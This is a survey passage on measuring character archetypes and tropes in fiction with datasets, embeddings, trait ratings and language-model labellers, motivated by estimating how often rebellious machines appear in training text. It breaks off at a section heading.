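Chang, Su and colleagues (2021) introduced the TiMoS dataset in *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films*. The dataset pairs 5,623 film synopses with 95 tropes. They started with the 144 most common tropes and dropped those that a synopsis can't reveal, such as a cameo by the director. A program is given a synopsis, which averages about 1,300 words, and picks every trope that applies. Random guessing gets an F1 of 0.14. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, reached 0.24 after training on the task. The best result was 0.25, from a network that combined information about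 words, sentences and relations between characters.

On a smaller test of 40 synopses with ten candidate tropes each, people scored 0.65 and the network scored 0.27. The human score fell to 0.50 when only tropes with clear evidence in the synopsis counted. Guessing helped because most of the wiki's editors had watched the film and could list tropes that the synopsis left out. For example, a synopsis may mention a sword fight but omit the beheading.

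Large language models did badly at first. In *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models* (2024), Su, Hsu and colleagues gave the TiMoS task to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It scored 0.15 when choosing from all 95 tropes at once and 0.27 when asked about one trope at a time. The 0.15 was no better than the result from a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which got 0.16 by answering "yes" almost every time.

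Another of their experiments is more worrying for counting villains. They inserted into synopses a passage from a different film that contained only part of a trope. For "Big Bad", the passage had a bad character who did not drive the story, and GPT-4 wrongly reported the trope in 73% of 30 synopses. For "Kick the Dog", in which a character does something cruel for no gain, the rate was 80%, and it rose to 97% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. A detector like this would often count a nasty character as the main villain.

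Su, Chao and colleagues (2024) attached the TiMoS labels to 684 whole films in *Investigating Video Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Tropes in Movies*. Google's Gemini 1.5 reached an F1 of about 0.40 from still frames, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. Their human score is based on the synopses, so it is only a rough comparison. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Even a perfect reader would score below 1, because correctly finding a trope that the wiki editors had missed would count as a mistake.

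*TrUMAn* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tests video more directly. It uses 2,423 clips from TV Tropes, about a minute long on average, and programs must pick the trope in each clip from a list of 132. A standard video model got 12.0% right and the paper's own model got 13.9%. People got 77%, but they chose from only five options. A program given a human description of each clip instead of the clip itself got 27.8%, so part of the difficulty was in turning pictures and sound into a story, which a text corpus doesn't require.

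Baruah and Narayanan's dataset, CHATTER, is the closest of these to a count of characters. It has 88,124 character-trope pairs, covering 2,998 characters in 660 films, and includes screenplays of about 25,000 words each. A program has to decide whether the character in each pair fits the trope, for example whether Severus Snape from *Harry Potter* is an anti-hero. The positive pairs come from the wiki's character pages. The wiki has no negative pairs, so Baruah and Narayanan created them. Some use a trope that the original trope's definition describes as an opposite, such as "Anti-Villain" for an anti-hero, and others use a random trope that the wiki does not list for the character. The random pairs will sometimes be wrong, because the wiki's editors may have missed a trope that fits.

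Baruah and Narayanan paid people to rate a sample of the pairs on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes", with three raters per pair. They kept the 1,061 pairs on which the ratings leaned clearly one way. Agreement among the raters was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The labels derived from the wiki matched the raters' judgment for 81% of the pairs. This is encouraging, but the figure is probably a little too high, because Baruah and Narayanan had removed the most ambiguous pairs and dismissed raters who disagreed with the wiki too often.

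The highest accuracy on these 1,061 pairs was 82%, which Gemini 1.5 Flash reached without a screenplay, using only the character's name, the film titles and the definition of the trope. It got 72% when given the full screenplay with codes in place of the characters' names. Baruah and Narayanan conclude that the models had probably trained on TV Tropes. The models could also have learned about Snape from reviews or fan fiction. Either way, CHATTER is a poor test of reading, but these results are fairly good evidence that models pick up the traits of individual characters from their training text.

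### One archetype, three prevalences

An invented example shows how much the unit matters. A training corpus has one billion tokens, of which 100 million come from 1,000 novels and screenplays. The rest is web text such as reviews, news, forum threads and recipes. A trope wiki covers the same 1,000 works.

A rebellious machine appears in 20 of the 1,000 works. The wiki has 40,000 examples of character tropes from the 1,000 works, and 120 of them describe a rebellious machine. Two famous films account for 100 of these, ten other works have two each, and the remaining eight have none because nobody wrote up their machines. In the works themselves, the passages with the machine average 20,000 tokens per work, or 400,000 in total. The web text contains another 7.6 million tokens about rebellious machines, in film reviews, jokes and arguments about AI.

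| Unit | With the archetype | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Wiki examples | 120 | 40,000 | 0.3% |
| Tokens | 8 million | 1 billion | 0.8% |

The share of works gives a machine with one scene the same weight as a machine that narrates the whole novel. The share of wiki examples is low partly because each work has dozens of other tropes, and it would change if fans took up a new favourite film. The share of tokens is the closest to what a model is trained on, because the training loss is a sum over tokens. In this example, 95% of the archetype's tokens are outside the 20 works. If the developers filtered out half of the web text about rebellious machines, the token share would fall to about 0.4% and the other two shares would stay the same. If they repeated some documents in training, the token share should include those tokens each time they were used.

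Token share is still a crude measure, because a thousand copies of one joke about HAL probably teach a model less than a thousand different stories would. An essay arguing that machines will never rebel also counts toward the share, so anyone counting villainous AI characters would want to separate portrayal from discussion.

It is also hard to measure, because a program that does well on CHATTER could fail badly on a corpus. About half of CHATTER's pairs are positive, while in the example only 0.8% of the tokens involve the archetype. Suppose a program catches 80% of the passages with a rebellious machine and correctly rejects 80% of the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that all passages are equally long. The share it flags is then

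$$0.8 \times 0.008 + 0.2 \times 0.992 \approx 0.205,$$

so it reports about 20% instead of 0.8%, and 97 of every 100 flagged passages are false alarms.

If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction. With $o$ for the flagged share, $s$ for the share of true cases that the program catches and $c$ for the share of other passages that it correctly rejects, the estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{o + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

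With the numbers above, this gives back 0.8%. But if the program rejected 79% of the other passages and the researchers believed it rejected 80%, they would get about 2.5%, three times the true figure. The wiki's definitions and labelled characters are a good start for building such a program. Testing it for this purpose mostly requires a large sample of ordinary passages that people have checked and found to contain no rebellious machine, which the wiki doesn't have.

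## Character embeddings and the map of 2,000 fictional characters, 2018 to 2026

Many researchers describe each character with a vector, a list of numbers, so they can measure how similar any two characters are. They use vectors because a trope label shows only whether a character fits a description, not how strongly, and two anti-heroes can have little else in common. They can compute the numbers from text with a language model, or collect them from people who rate characters on traits.

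### From text to a vector

An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes for a piece of text, usually from the activations in one of its last layers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Older methods gave every word one fixed vector. Models such as BERT (2018) give a word a different embedding in each sentence, so "cold" has different embeddings in "a cold reply" and "a cold bath".

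In *Components of Character*, Anderson (2025) turned the characters of six Jane Austen novels into vectors in several ways. The first step was to find every mention of each character, which is difficult in Austen because the same person goes by several names. Elizabeth Bennet is "Lizzy" to her family and "Miss Eliza Bennet" to Caroline Bingley, and other people call her "Miss Bennet" only when her elder sister is absent. Anderson used two existing programs and corrected their output with a handwritten list of names.

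The programs then collected the words around each character's name, such as verbs for what she does and adjectives that describe her, and also her dialogue. A language model computed an embedding $e_i$ for each word in its sentence, or for each quotation as a whole. The character's vector is the average of these embeddings after subtracting $\bar{e}$, the mean of all embeddings of that kind:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} (e_i - \bar{e}),$$

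where $n_c$ is the number of words or quotations for the character. This number varies enormously. For Elinor Dashwood, a heroine of *Sense and Sensibility*, one program found 2,051 events and 435 quotations. For her youngest sister, Margaret, it found 35 events and 11 quotations, so Margaret's vector is much noisier.

Anderson also tried a method that doesn't use the text of the novels. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each character, and another model computed an embedding of the description. This works only because GPT-4 almost certainly trained on all six novels and on many web pages about them. Its description of Margaret therefore draws on critics and fans as well as on Austen. Anderson expects the method to do much worse on obscure authors.

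### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of resemblance between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The fraction equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

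Suppose a character scores 2 for boldness, 1 for talkativeness and −2 for tidiness, and another scores 1, 2 and −2. Then

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 + (-2)(-2)}{\sqrt{4 + 1 + 4} \, \sqrt{1 + 4 + 4}} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89,$$

so they are very similar. If we doubled all of the second character's scores, the result would still be 0.89. Cosine similarity ignores length, and would rate a mildly cruel character and a monstrous one as identical if their traits were in the same proportions.

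### The Austen benchmark

Anderson tested the vectors on AustenAlike, a benchmark that Yang and Anderson introduced in 2024. It covers 109 characters and defines resemblance in three ways. The first groups characters by gender, age, rank, wealth and marital status, and the second by their role in the plot, such as heroine, deceiver or parent. The third uses expert comparisons. Yang and Anderson went through 43 volumes of *Persuasions*, the journal of the Jane Austen Society of North America, and recorded 5,740 comparisons between characters. For example, critics in the journal compare Edward Ferrars to Frank Churchill because both are secretly engaged, and Isabella Thorpe to Lydia Bennet because both are flirts.

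In the expert part, Anderson checked whether characters that critics compare more often also have more similar vectors. A more lenient test took the character whom critics most often compare to, say, Emma Woodhouse, and checked whether that character was among the ten nearest to Emma. Random guessing would succeed about 9% of the time, with ten chances among 108 other characters. (The paper gives 4.7%, which looks like a slip.)

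| Source of the vector | Correlation with critics' comparisons | Critics' top match among the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 0.40 | 34% |
| Single descriptive words | 0.28 | 29% |
| Descriptive phrases | 0.29 | 69% |
| Dialogue | 0.27 | 56% |
| All extracted features | 0.40 | 39% |
| GPT-4's descriptions | 0.36 | 80% |

GPT-4's descriptions did best on the lenient test. Asking GPT-4 directly which characters are alike did much worse, reaching at most 56%. On the correlation, the descriptions were no better than a list of verbs. Combining all the extracted features didn't help, which suggests that the features contain much the same information.

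Anderson also compared the ten nearest characters with the ten that critics mention most. The number of names on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, never averaged more than 0.03. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% figure, because one shared name in 80% of cases would give an average of at least 0.04. But even an average several times higher would mean that the two lists were mostly different.

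The benchmark may explain some of the gap. Critics write more about Elizabeth Bennet than about Margaret Dashwood, so the number of comparisons depends on fame as well as resemblance, and even a perfect measure of resemblance would not correlate perfectly with that number. Anderson also found mistakes about the characters in roughly 10% of the reasons GPT-4 gave for its direct comparisons. For example, it described the unmarried Miss Bates as a widow and confused Fanny Price's father with her brother in all five attempts. Current models would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

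### What else the vectors pick up

A vector built from text also reflects where the character lives and what the book is about. Anderson notes that characters in *Northanger Abbey* read a lot because reading is a theme of the novel, which makes their vectors similar even when their personalities differ.

With the vectors from GPT-4's descriptions, a character's nearest neighbour had the same gender 69% of the time. When Anderson excluded characters from the same novel, this rose to 99%. The share of deceivers, such as Wickham and Willoughby, whose nearest neighbour was another deceiver rose from 33% to 67%. The descriptions probably mention the same houses and relatives for everyone in a novel, which would place husbands near their wives and deceivers near the people they deceive.

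All of these characters come from one author writing in one genre. In a mixed corpus, genre and style would affect the vectors more. A gentle detective and a brutal one may have similar vectors just because both are described alongside corpses and alibis. Researchers could subtract the average vector of each book's cast, but like Bamman and colleagues' correction for the author, this would also remove any trait that the whole cast shares.

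Anyone searching a training corpus for rebellious machines by looking for vectors close to HAL's should first check what else the matches have in common. If most of them are on spaceships, the search may have matched on genre rather than rebellion.

### Trait vectors from 72 million ratings

The individual numbers in an embedding have no names, so a high similarity doesn't show how two characters are alike. A trait vector avoids this problem by scoring a character on many named traits. In *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia* (2025), Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues, mostly at the University of Vermont, used such vectors to map 2,000 characters from 341 stories.

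The scores come from an online quiz run by the Open-Source Psychometrics Project, which matches people to the fictional characters they most resemble. *Representation and Archetypes in Fictional Media*, a 2025 student project, explains that people first rate themselves and can then rate the characters. They move a slider with 101 positions between two opposed traits, such as "kind" and "cruel" or "orderly" and "chaotic". Some of the 464 pairs are less obvious, such as "lion" and "zebra" or "tailor" and "blacksmith".

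*Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,099,735 ratings, an average of about 78 for each combination of character and trait. The number of ratings per character ranges from 3,870, or roughly eight per trait, to 300,067, or almost 650 per trait.

Many of the 464 traits overlap. Raters who call a character diligent will usually also call the character motivated and persistent. Dodds and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that replaces overlapping measurements with a smaller number of independent ones. Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026), in *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'*, describe the preparation. They rescale the sliders to run from −½ to +½, so that 0 is the midpoint. The scores form a matrix $X$ with a row for each trait and a column for each character, and SVD factors it as

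$$X = U \Sigma V^{T}.$$

The columns of $U$ are directions in the space of traits, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The method chooses the first direction so that the characters' squared scores along it add up to as much as possible. It chooses the second in the same way from the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each direction, and $V$ describes the characters. To find every character's position on the new axes, one computes

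$$Y = U^{T} X.$$

An invented case with three traits and four characters is small enough to check by hand. The rows of $X$ are boldness, diligence and cruelty. The columns are a warlord, a knight, a cowardly bully and a kindly layabout:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.3 & -0.4 & -0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & -0.3 & -0.4 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 & 0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0 & -0.71 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

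The first column of $U$ gives equal weight to boldness and diligence, which go together in these characters. The second column is cruelty alone. The third is the small remaining difference between boldness and diligence. The warlord's position on the first axis is $0.71 \times 0.4 + 0.71 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.2 \approx 0.50$. Doing the same for every entry gives

$$Y = U^{T} X \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.50 & -0.50 & -0.50 \\ 0.20 & -0.20 & 0.20 & -0.20 \\ 0.07 & -0.07 & -0.07 & 0.07 \end{pmatrix}.$$

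An axis's share of the variance is the sum of the squares in its row of $Y$ divided by the sum of the squares in all rows. Here the shares are 84%, 14% and 2%, so we could drop the third axis and lose very little. Without it, the warlord and the knight are equally strong and differ only in cruelty.

### The six dimensions

With the real ratings, Dodds and colleagues kept and named six axes. Beauregard and colleagues give the following shares of variance:

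| Axis | Traits at the first end | Traits at the second end | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool–Hero | weak, incompetent, lazy | powerful, capable, purposeful | 24.4% |
| Angel–Demon | safe, pure, humble | dangerous, corrupt, arrogant | 20.4% |
| Traditionalist–Adventurer | serious, predictable, humourless | playful, unpredictable, creative | 14.6% |
| Lone Wolf–Diva | rugged, stoic, independent | refined, dramatic, dependent | 6.2% |
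| Outcast–Sophisticate | unlucky, unsophisticated, traumatised | fortunate, sophisticated, confident | 5.1% |
| Brute–Geek | physical, mainstream, simple-minded | intellectual, weird, complex | 3.8% |

The six axes together explain 74.6% of the variance, and the other 458 share the rest. For 99.2% of the characters, the largest score is on one of these six. We would expect most characters to score highest on one of them even if characters didn't fall into types, because SVD puts the strongest axes first, so this result is not strong evidence for the archetypes.

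Variance usually measures distance from the average, but Zhang and colleagues mention no step that subtracts the average character, so their figures apparently measure distance from the middle of the sliders. If so, part of the 24.4% reflects what most characters share instead of how they differ, because the typical character, male or female, leans towards Hero.

The ends of the axes give twelve basic archetypes. In the lecture slides *Archetypometrics*, Dodds (2025) also counts 60 combinations of two and 160 of three, for 232 in total. For example, an Adventurer-Demon is a chaos agent, and a Traditionalist-Demon-Hero is a tyrant.

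As the tyrant shows, "Hero" on this map means someone powerful and capable, rather than a good person or the main character, so a competent villain will score well. Zhang and colleagues place Monica Geller from *Friends* far towards Hero largely because raters find her neat, focused and hard-working. Anyone using the axis to find heroes in Propp's sense, where the hero is a role in the story, would get the wrong characters.

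### Buffy and Bella on the map

Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Buffy versus Bella*, compare the heroines of two vampire stories. Buffy Summers, in the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, hunts vampires. Bella Swan, in the *Twilight* novels and films, falls in love with one. (Buffy does too, but it is less of a full-time occupation.)

Buffy is an Adventurer-Hero, a combination that accounts for 75.8% of her trait vector. Her closest matches are women from adventure stories, such as Marion Ravenwood from *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. Bella is a weak Outcast, with 46.8% of her vector along that axis and no other strong leaning. Her vector is also shorter than Buffy's, which means her ratings are less extreme. Ranked by vector length, Buffy is 646th of the 2,000 characters and Bella is 1,388th.

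The cosine similarity between Buffy and Bella is −0.13, so they are nearly unrelated. Raters see both as protagonists who care more about love than money, but they see Buffy as sporty, coordinated and outgoing, and Bella as bookish, clumsy and withdrawn. The two vampires they love, Angel and Edward Cullen, have a similarity of 0.79. The stories therefore give very different heroines similar love interests, a pattern that a list of tropes would not easily reveal.

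Two of the three closest matches for Bella in *Twilight* are Joel in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* and Tom in *(500) Days of Summer*. Both are unhappy men in love, and neither story involves vampires. Vectors built from the text of *Twilight* would probably have placed Bella near other characters who spend time with vampires. The ratings have a clear advantage here because raters can ignore the setting.

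Beauregard and colleagues go further and argue that Bella conforms to traditional femininity while Buffy mostly breaks with it. The ratings fit this claim, but much of the argument relies on the plots and on earlier criticism. The map mainly supports the argument's initial description of the two characters.

Researchers can also easily explain almost any similarity score after seeing it. In the *Friends* study, Zhang and colleagues use a similarity measure that accounts for length and runs from −100 to 100. They interpret Joey and Phoebe's score of 53.8 as a shared role in the comedy, and Phoebe and Ross's score of −27.0 as dramatic tension. The show's main couples, Rachel and Ross and Monica and Chandler, score near zero, which they interpret as a sign of complementary personalities. But about 93% of all pairs in the data score between −27.0 and 53.8, so a score near zero isn't unusual.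 Testing their interpretation would require comparing many fictional couples with pairs of characters who aren't in love.

### Where the axes come from

Dodds and colleagues describe the archetypes as an empirical discovery, which is partly right. The directions follow from the ratings, and nobody programmed SVD to look for heroes or demons. But SVD outputs only numbers, and the researchers chose the names by looking at the traits and characters at each end of a direction. Dodds's slides offer "Zeros–Heroes" and "Saints–Sinners" as alternative names for the first two axes.

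The researchers also chose how many axes to keep. The clearest drop in the table comes after the third axis, from 14.6% to 6.2%, so someone else might have kept three. The axes could also point in other directions, since any other pair of perpendicular lines in the plane of the first two would describe the characters equally well. One such line would run from wicked fools to kind heroes, which many people would call bad and good.

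*Ousiometrics* (2021), from the same lab, proposes, based on other data, that the meanings of words vary mainly in power, danger and structure. The first three published character axes line up with these dimensions without any rotation, and the words "foolish", "heroic", "angelic" and "demonic" fall where the character map would put them. This match makes it less likely that the axes are an accident of the quiz, but they may describe how English speakers use adjectives in general rather than anything specific to characters.

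The percentages also depend on the questionnaire. Dodds's list of traits includes "diligent–lazy", "motivated–unmotivated", "workaholic–slacker", "go-getter–slugabed" and "active–slothful", which all measure nearly the same thing. In the toy case, adding a second question with the same answers as the one about cruelty would raise the cruelty axis's share from 14% to 24% without any change in the characters. Fool–Hero may therefore come first partly because the quiz has so many words for hard work. The lab also analysed two smaller versions of the data, with 800 and 1,600 characters, but both come from the same expanding quiz, so they don't test the effect of using a different list of traits.

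### Who rated which stories

The raters were unpaid volunteers who had come for a personality quiz. Beauregard and colleagues point out that many were probably fans, since the site asks people to rate only characters they know. Fans of *Twilight* may see Bella differently from people who stopped reading after one chapter. Raters may also judge many traits from a general impression. Someone who likes a character might move all the sliders towards flattering traits, which would make the traits look more closely connected than they are in the story.

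Dodds describes the stories in his slides as Western literature, film and television. The list includes *Hamlet*, *The Odyssey* and *Pride and Prejudice*, but most of it is recent American film and television, with a few Asian works such as *Naruto*, *Parasite* and *Squid Game*. The characters include machines such as the T-800 from *Terminator 2* and Ava from *Ex Machina*, but not HAL, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* is not on the list.

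Famous stories are also not a fair sample of stories. Among the 782 women and 1,217 men in the data, Beauregard and colleagues found that women score higher on Hero, with a median of 2.09 against 1.41 for men. If minor or incompetent women are less likely than similar men to become famous enough for the quiz, the women in it would look more heroic than women in fiction generally.

The map's main limitation for studying a training corpus is that it has no data on how often each character appears in text. Every character counts once, whether people have written ten pages about them or ten million. The number of ratings can't substitute for this data, because it reflects what visitors to one website had watched. If 30% of the 2,000 characters leaned towards Demon, those characters could still account for far more or far less than 30% of the character mentions in a model's training text.

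Researchers placed language models on this map in 2026. To use it for a corpus, they would need to find the characters in ordinary text, score each one on the same traits and weight the results by the number of tokens. Collecting another 72 million human ratings is hardly practical, so a program would have to do the scoring from the text, accurately enough to replace the fans' ratings.

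## Language models as readers and writers of characters, 2024 to 2026

A language model is the obvious replacement for the fans' ratings. Researchers used to need a large set of labelled examples to train a classifier for each character type, but now they can describe the type in a prompt. Liu and colleagues think this means abstract literary ideas take much less work to test, although models are hard to compare because the field has no shared benchmark.

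### Labelling characters with a prompt

To count the rebellious machines in a corpus, researchers would first split the documents into passages, perhaps using a keyword filter to discard those that don't mention AI, and list the characters in each passage. For each character, they would give a language model the passage, an instruction and usually a list of labels with definitions. The model would return a label in a fixed format that another program can count. People would label a sample of the same passages without seeing the model's answers, so that the researchers could compare the two sets of labels.

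Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, used a very simple version of this. They gave GPT-4 a passage and a statement, such as "This passage focuses on the characters' emotions", and asked it to score the feature as 2 (strongly present), 1 (weakly present) or 0 (absent). Their 15 statements covered perspective, time and setting, so they describe how a passage tells its story rather than what type of character it contains. A sixteenth statement, that the characters' emotions influence the weather, was meant to be false for every passage. GPT-4 always scored it 0, so it was at least not agreeing with every statement.

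Three students labelled ten passages for each of the 15 statements. Their agreement was only 0.38 after correcting for chance, and all three gave the same answer in 43% of cases. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.79 against the majority answer. This rose to 0.95 when Piper and Bagga accepted any answer that at least one student had given. That standard is lenient because the model can't be wrong when the three students give three different answers on a three-point scale.

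GPT-4 was perfect at finding dialogue but scored only 0.42 on concrete detail, a feature on which the three students never all agreed. These figures are rough because there were only ten passages per feature, but it makes sense that a model would do worst where people disagree about the right answer.

Piper and Bagga also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on GPT-4's labels for 4,800 passages, which raised its F1 from 0.51 to 0.76. A small model is useful for large corpora because running the best available model over trillions of tokens would be very expensive. The trained model presumably reproduces GPT-4's mistakes as well.

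### Labels without a list

*Evaluating Taxonomy Free Character Role Labeling (TF-CRL) in News Stories* (Hobson, Ruths and Piper, 2025) uses a language model to write a short label for each character, instead of forcing every character into a category from a fixed list. The label has a core role and an optional modifier, as in "Resilient Leader" or "Scapegoated Visionary".

Three models and a group of trained students labelled characters in 120 news articles. Crowd workers then read each article and ranked four labels for one of its characters, one from each model and one from a student. GPT-4o's labels ranked best on average (2.05), and the students' ranked worst (2.78). The workers judged 97% of GPT-4o's labels faithful to the article, compared with 81% of the students'. Agreement among the workers ranged from 0.28 to 0.64, depending on the question and the measure. So people tend to prefer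 the models' labels, but they often disagree about which label is best, and they can prefer a label because it is well phrased.

Labels that a model chooses freely preserve distinctions that a fixed list loses. In articles about the war in Ukraine, GPT-4o often called Volodymyr Zelenskyy a "resilient" leader and Vladimir Putin an "authoritarian" one. In articles about technology, many characters were investors or observers, who don't fit a list of heroes, villains and victims.

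The drawback is the number of labels. Across five news topics, GPT-4o produced 31,192 different ones, and merging near-synonyms still left 25,458. Hobson and colleagues merged them using embeddings, which are bad at separating opposites such as "protagonist" and "antagonist" or "accuser" and "accused". Mistakenly merging such opposites would invalidate a count of villains. For a training corpus, it may work better to use free labels on a sample to find out which types occur, then write a fixed list for the full count.

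### A test of Frye and Jung

A list of archetypes can also come from literary theory. Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models*, combined Frye's four genres with Jung's archetypes. They turned Jung's parts of the psyche into four characters (a protagonist, a mentor, an antagonist and a companion) and gave each a different name in each genre, which makes 16 roles. For example, the antagonist of a tragedy is the "order restorer", like Macduff in *Macbeth*.

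The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 propose ten works per genre and a character for each role, then reviewed its suggestions to get 160 valid pairings of a character with a role. They created 30 invalid pairings by swapping two characters or promoting a minor one, such as making Rosencrantz instead of Ophelia the "ill-fated partner" in *Hamlet*. They then had six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each pairing was justified.

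On average, the models accepted 76.1% of the valid pairings and rejected 88.9% of the invalid ones. The mean of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 82.5%; guessing would give 50%. Agreement between the models was 0.600 after correcting for chance, and all six gave the same answer on 113 of the 190 pairings. Tragedy was the easiest genre, at 89.9%, and satire the hardest, at 77.1%.

Balanced accuracy by role ranged from 52.5% for satire's "rebellion partner" to 99.2% for its protagonist, the "nonconformist". Each of these two figures depends on only two invalid pairings, so the true range may be much narrower.

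Some of the models' errors give reasonable grounds for questioning the answer key. The key lists Anna Scott, the film star whom the hero of *Notting Hill* falls in love with, as the villain. It lists Count Almaviva in *The Marriage of Figaro* as the "lad in love", though he spends the play trying to seduce another man's fiancée. In *Brave New World*, five of the six models chose Helmholtz Watson over the cowardly Bernard Marx as the rebellion partner, as many human readers would.

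### Reading or remembering

Soares de Lima and colleagues argue that agreement among such different models reflects the structure of the stories rather than the quirks of any one model. But the prompt contained only the title, genre, characters' names and proposed roles. Without any text from the story, the models had to rely on their training data, which would include study guides and criticism as well as the works themselves. Models from different companies train on much of the same web text and could agree for that reason alone. The test shows that models have learned a lot about famous characters and can apply unfamiliar role names to them, but it can't show that they would find the same roles in a story nobody has written about.

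Other results also suggest that models rely heavily on names. In the CHATTER tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged tropes better from a character's name alone than from a full screenplay with the names hidden. Barancová and Sileno, in *Narrative Similarity Detection Using Character Roles*, gave embedding models 9,778 film summaries and checked whether the closest match to each was another summary of the same film. With the original names, the models matched 88% to 95% of summaries correctly, depending on the model. After software replaced the names of people, places and organisations, the figure fell to between 38% and 56%. A method that compared only lists of names reached 86%.

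Barancová and Sileno also had a small language model label the characters in the renamed summaries. Matching on the labels alone identified the right film about 22% of the time, far above chance with thousands of summaries to choose from. Adding the labels to the embeddings of the renamed summaries improved every model, though the best one rose only from 61% to 63%. So role labels carry some information about a story that doesn't depend on names.

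When a language model labels archetypes, its memory of a well-known character can help or mislead it. A forum post that mentions HAL in passing may not explain who HAL is, but a model that knows the film can fill in the rest. If a fan story has HAL make peace with the crew, however, a model that relies on HAL's reputation would wrongly label the character a rebellious machine. Researchers could measure this problem by testing the model on new stories with unknown characters and on old stories with the names or plot changed.

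### Correcting a count for labelling errors

A language model's counts of a rare archetype need the same correction as in the trope-wiki example. Here $o$ is the share of documents that the model flags, $s$ is its sensitivity (how many true cases it catches) and $c$ is its specificity (how many of the others it correctly rejects):

$$\hat{q} = \frac{o + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

If a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of documents as containing an archetype, the estimated true share is $0.03 / 0.75 = 4\%$. If the specificity is instead 0.93, the estimate falls to $0.01 / 0.73$, or about 1.4%. At 0.92, it falls to zero.

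Nobody would notice a difference of two percentage points by browsing the labeller's output. Researchers would have to check about 1,800 documents that don't contain the archetype to measure a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point. Even then, the estimate could be from 2.7% to 5.3%, before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity.

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how such errors distort real counts. CASPER is a set of prompts with which a language model, here Llama-70B, classifies a story's protagonist on eight pairs of opposites from literary theory. For example, a character can be stylised (idealised, exaggerated or conventional) or natural, and can stand only for themselves (literal) or also for an idea (symbolic). A dynamic character changes during the story, and a closed one has nothing left unresolved at the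 end.

To test CASPER, human annotators labelled the protagonists of 100 short stories, half written by people and half by GPT-4o-mini. Agreement between the annotators was 0.56. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares and F1 scores.

| Label | Share according to people | Share according to the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 72% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
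| Literal | 34% | 59% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Dynamic | 73% | 68% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Closed | 41% | 25% | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The count of dynamic characters is nearly right, partly because the model's false positives and false negatives almost cancel out. The count of literal characters is much too high because the model labels almost half of the symbolic characters as literal. The model also misses more than a third of the stylised characters, which are the closest of the four to what this subject calls archetypes.

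### The characters that models write

Brei and colleagues built CASPER to find out whether models write the same kinds of characters as people. They collected 200 recent human stories from a Reddit forum, 50 in each of four genres. Llama-70B wrote a prompt to match each story, and eight models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o-mini, wrote 4,400 stories from the prompts. All eight are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

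Human and generated stories had the same majority label on seven of the eight pairs. They differed on closure, where most of the generated protagonists reached a clear resolution, while most of the human writers left something open. The generated protagonists were also more often stylised and more likely to change during the story. Larger and smaller models wrote much the same characters, though those from smaller models were somewhat more often stylised. Brei and colleagues conclude that models tend to "play it safe" and tie up loose ends.

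That fits many people's experience of generated fiction, but labelling errors make the size of the difference hard to judge. CASPER labelled 59% of the protagonists in generated science fiction and fantasy as closed. Correcting that figure using the test results for closure gives a true share of 111%, which is impossible. Either CASPER recognises closed characters better in these stories than it did in the test, or the test had too few closed characters (41) to measure CASPER's sensitivity well. In the first case, CASPER may also recognise closure better in generated stories than in human ones, which would exaggerate the difference. Separate error rates for human and generated stories would settle this. A different labeller would also help, because Llama-70B labelled all the stories after writing the prompts and some of the stories itself.

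*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) presents a corpus for studying how the prompt affects the characters that language models write. It contains 25,920 film synopses in English and French, written by two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each synopsis corresponds to one combination of ten settings, including the genre, the period, the protagonist's gender, and the gender and nationality of the imaginary scriptwriter the model is asked to play. Because the design covers every combination equally, researchers can vary one setting and average over the others.

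Escouflaire has published only early results. In the action films, mercenaries and detectives are more often men, while hackers and journalists are more often women. Words like "deadly" and "underworld" are more typical when the prompt describes the scriptwriter as a man, and words like "mother" and "secret" are more typical when it describes the scriptwriter as a woman. The planned comparison with human synopses is still to come, so these patterns could be weaker or stronger than those in real films.

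Llama-3-8B also extracted each character's gender, occupation and role. Escouflaire describes checks on the format of this output, but not on its accuracy. The models also don't always follow the settings. The prompt for the published example asks for a male protagonist, but the protagonist is a female spy called Colette.

### Playing villains

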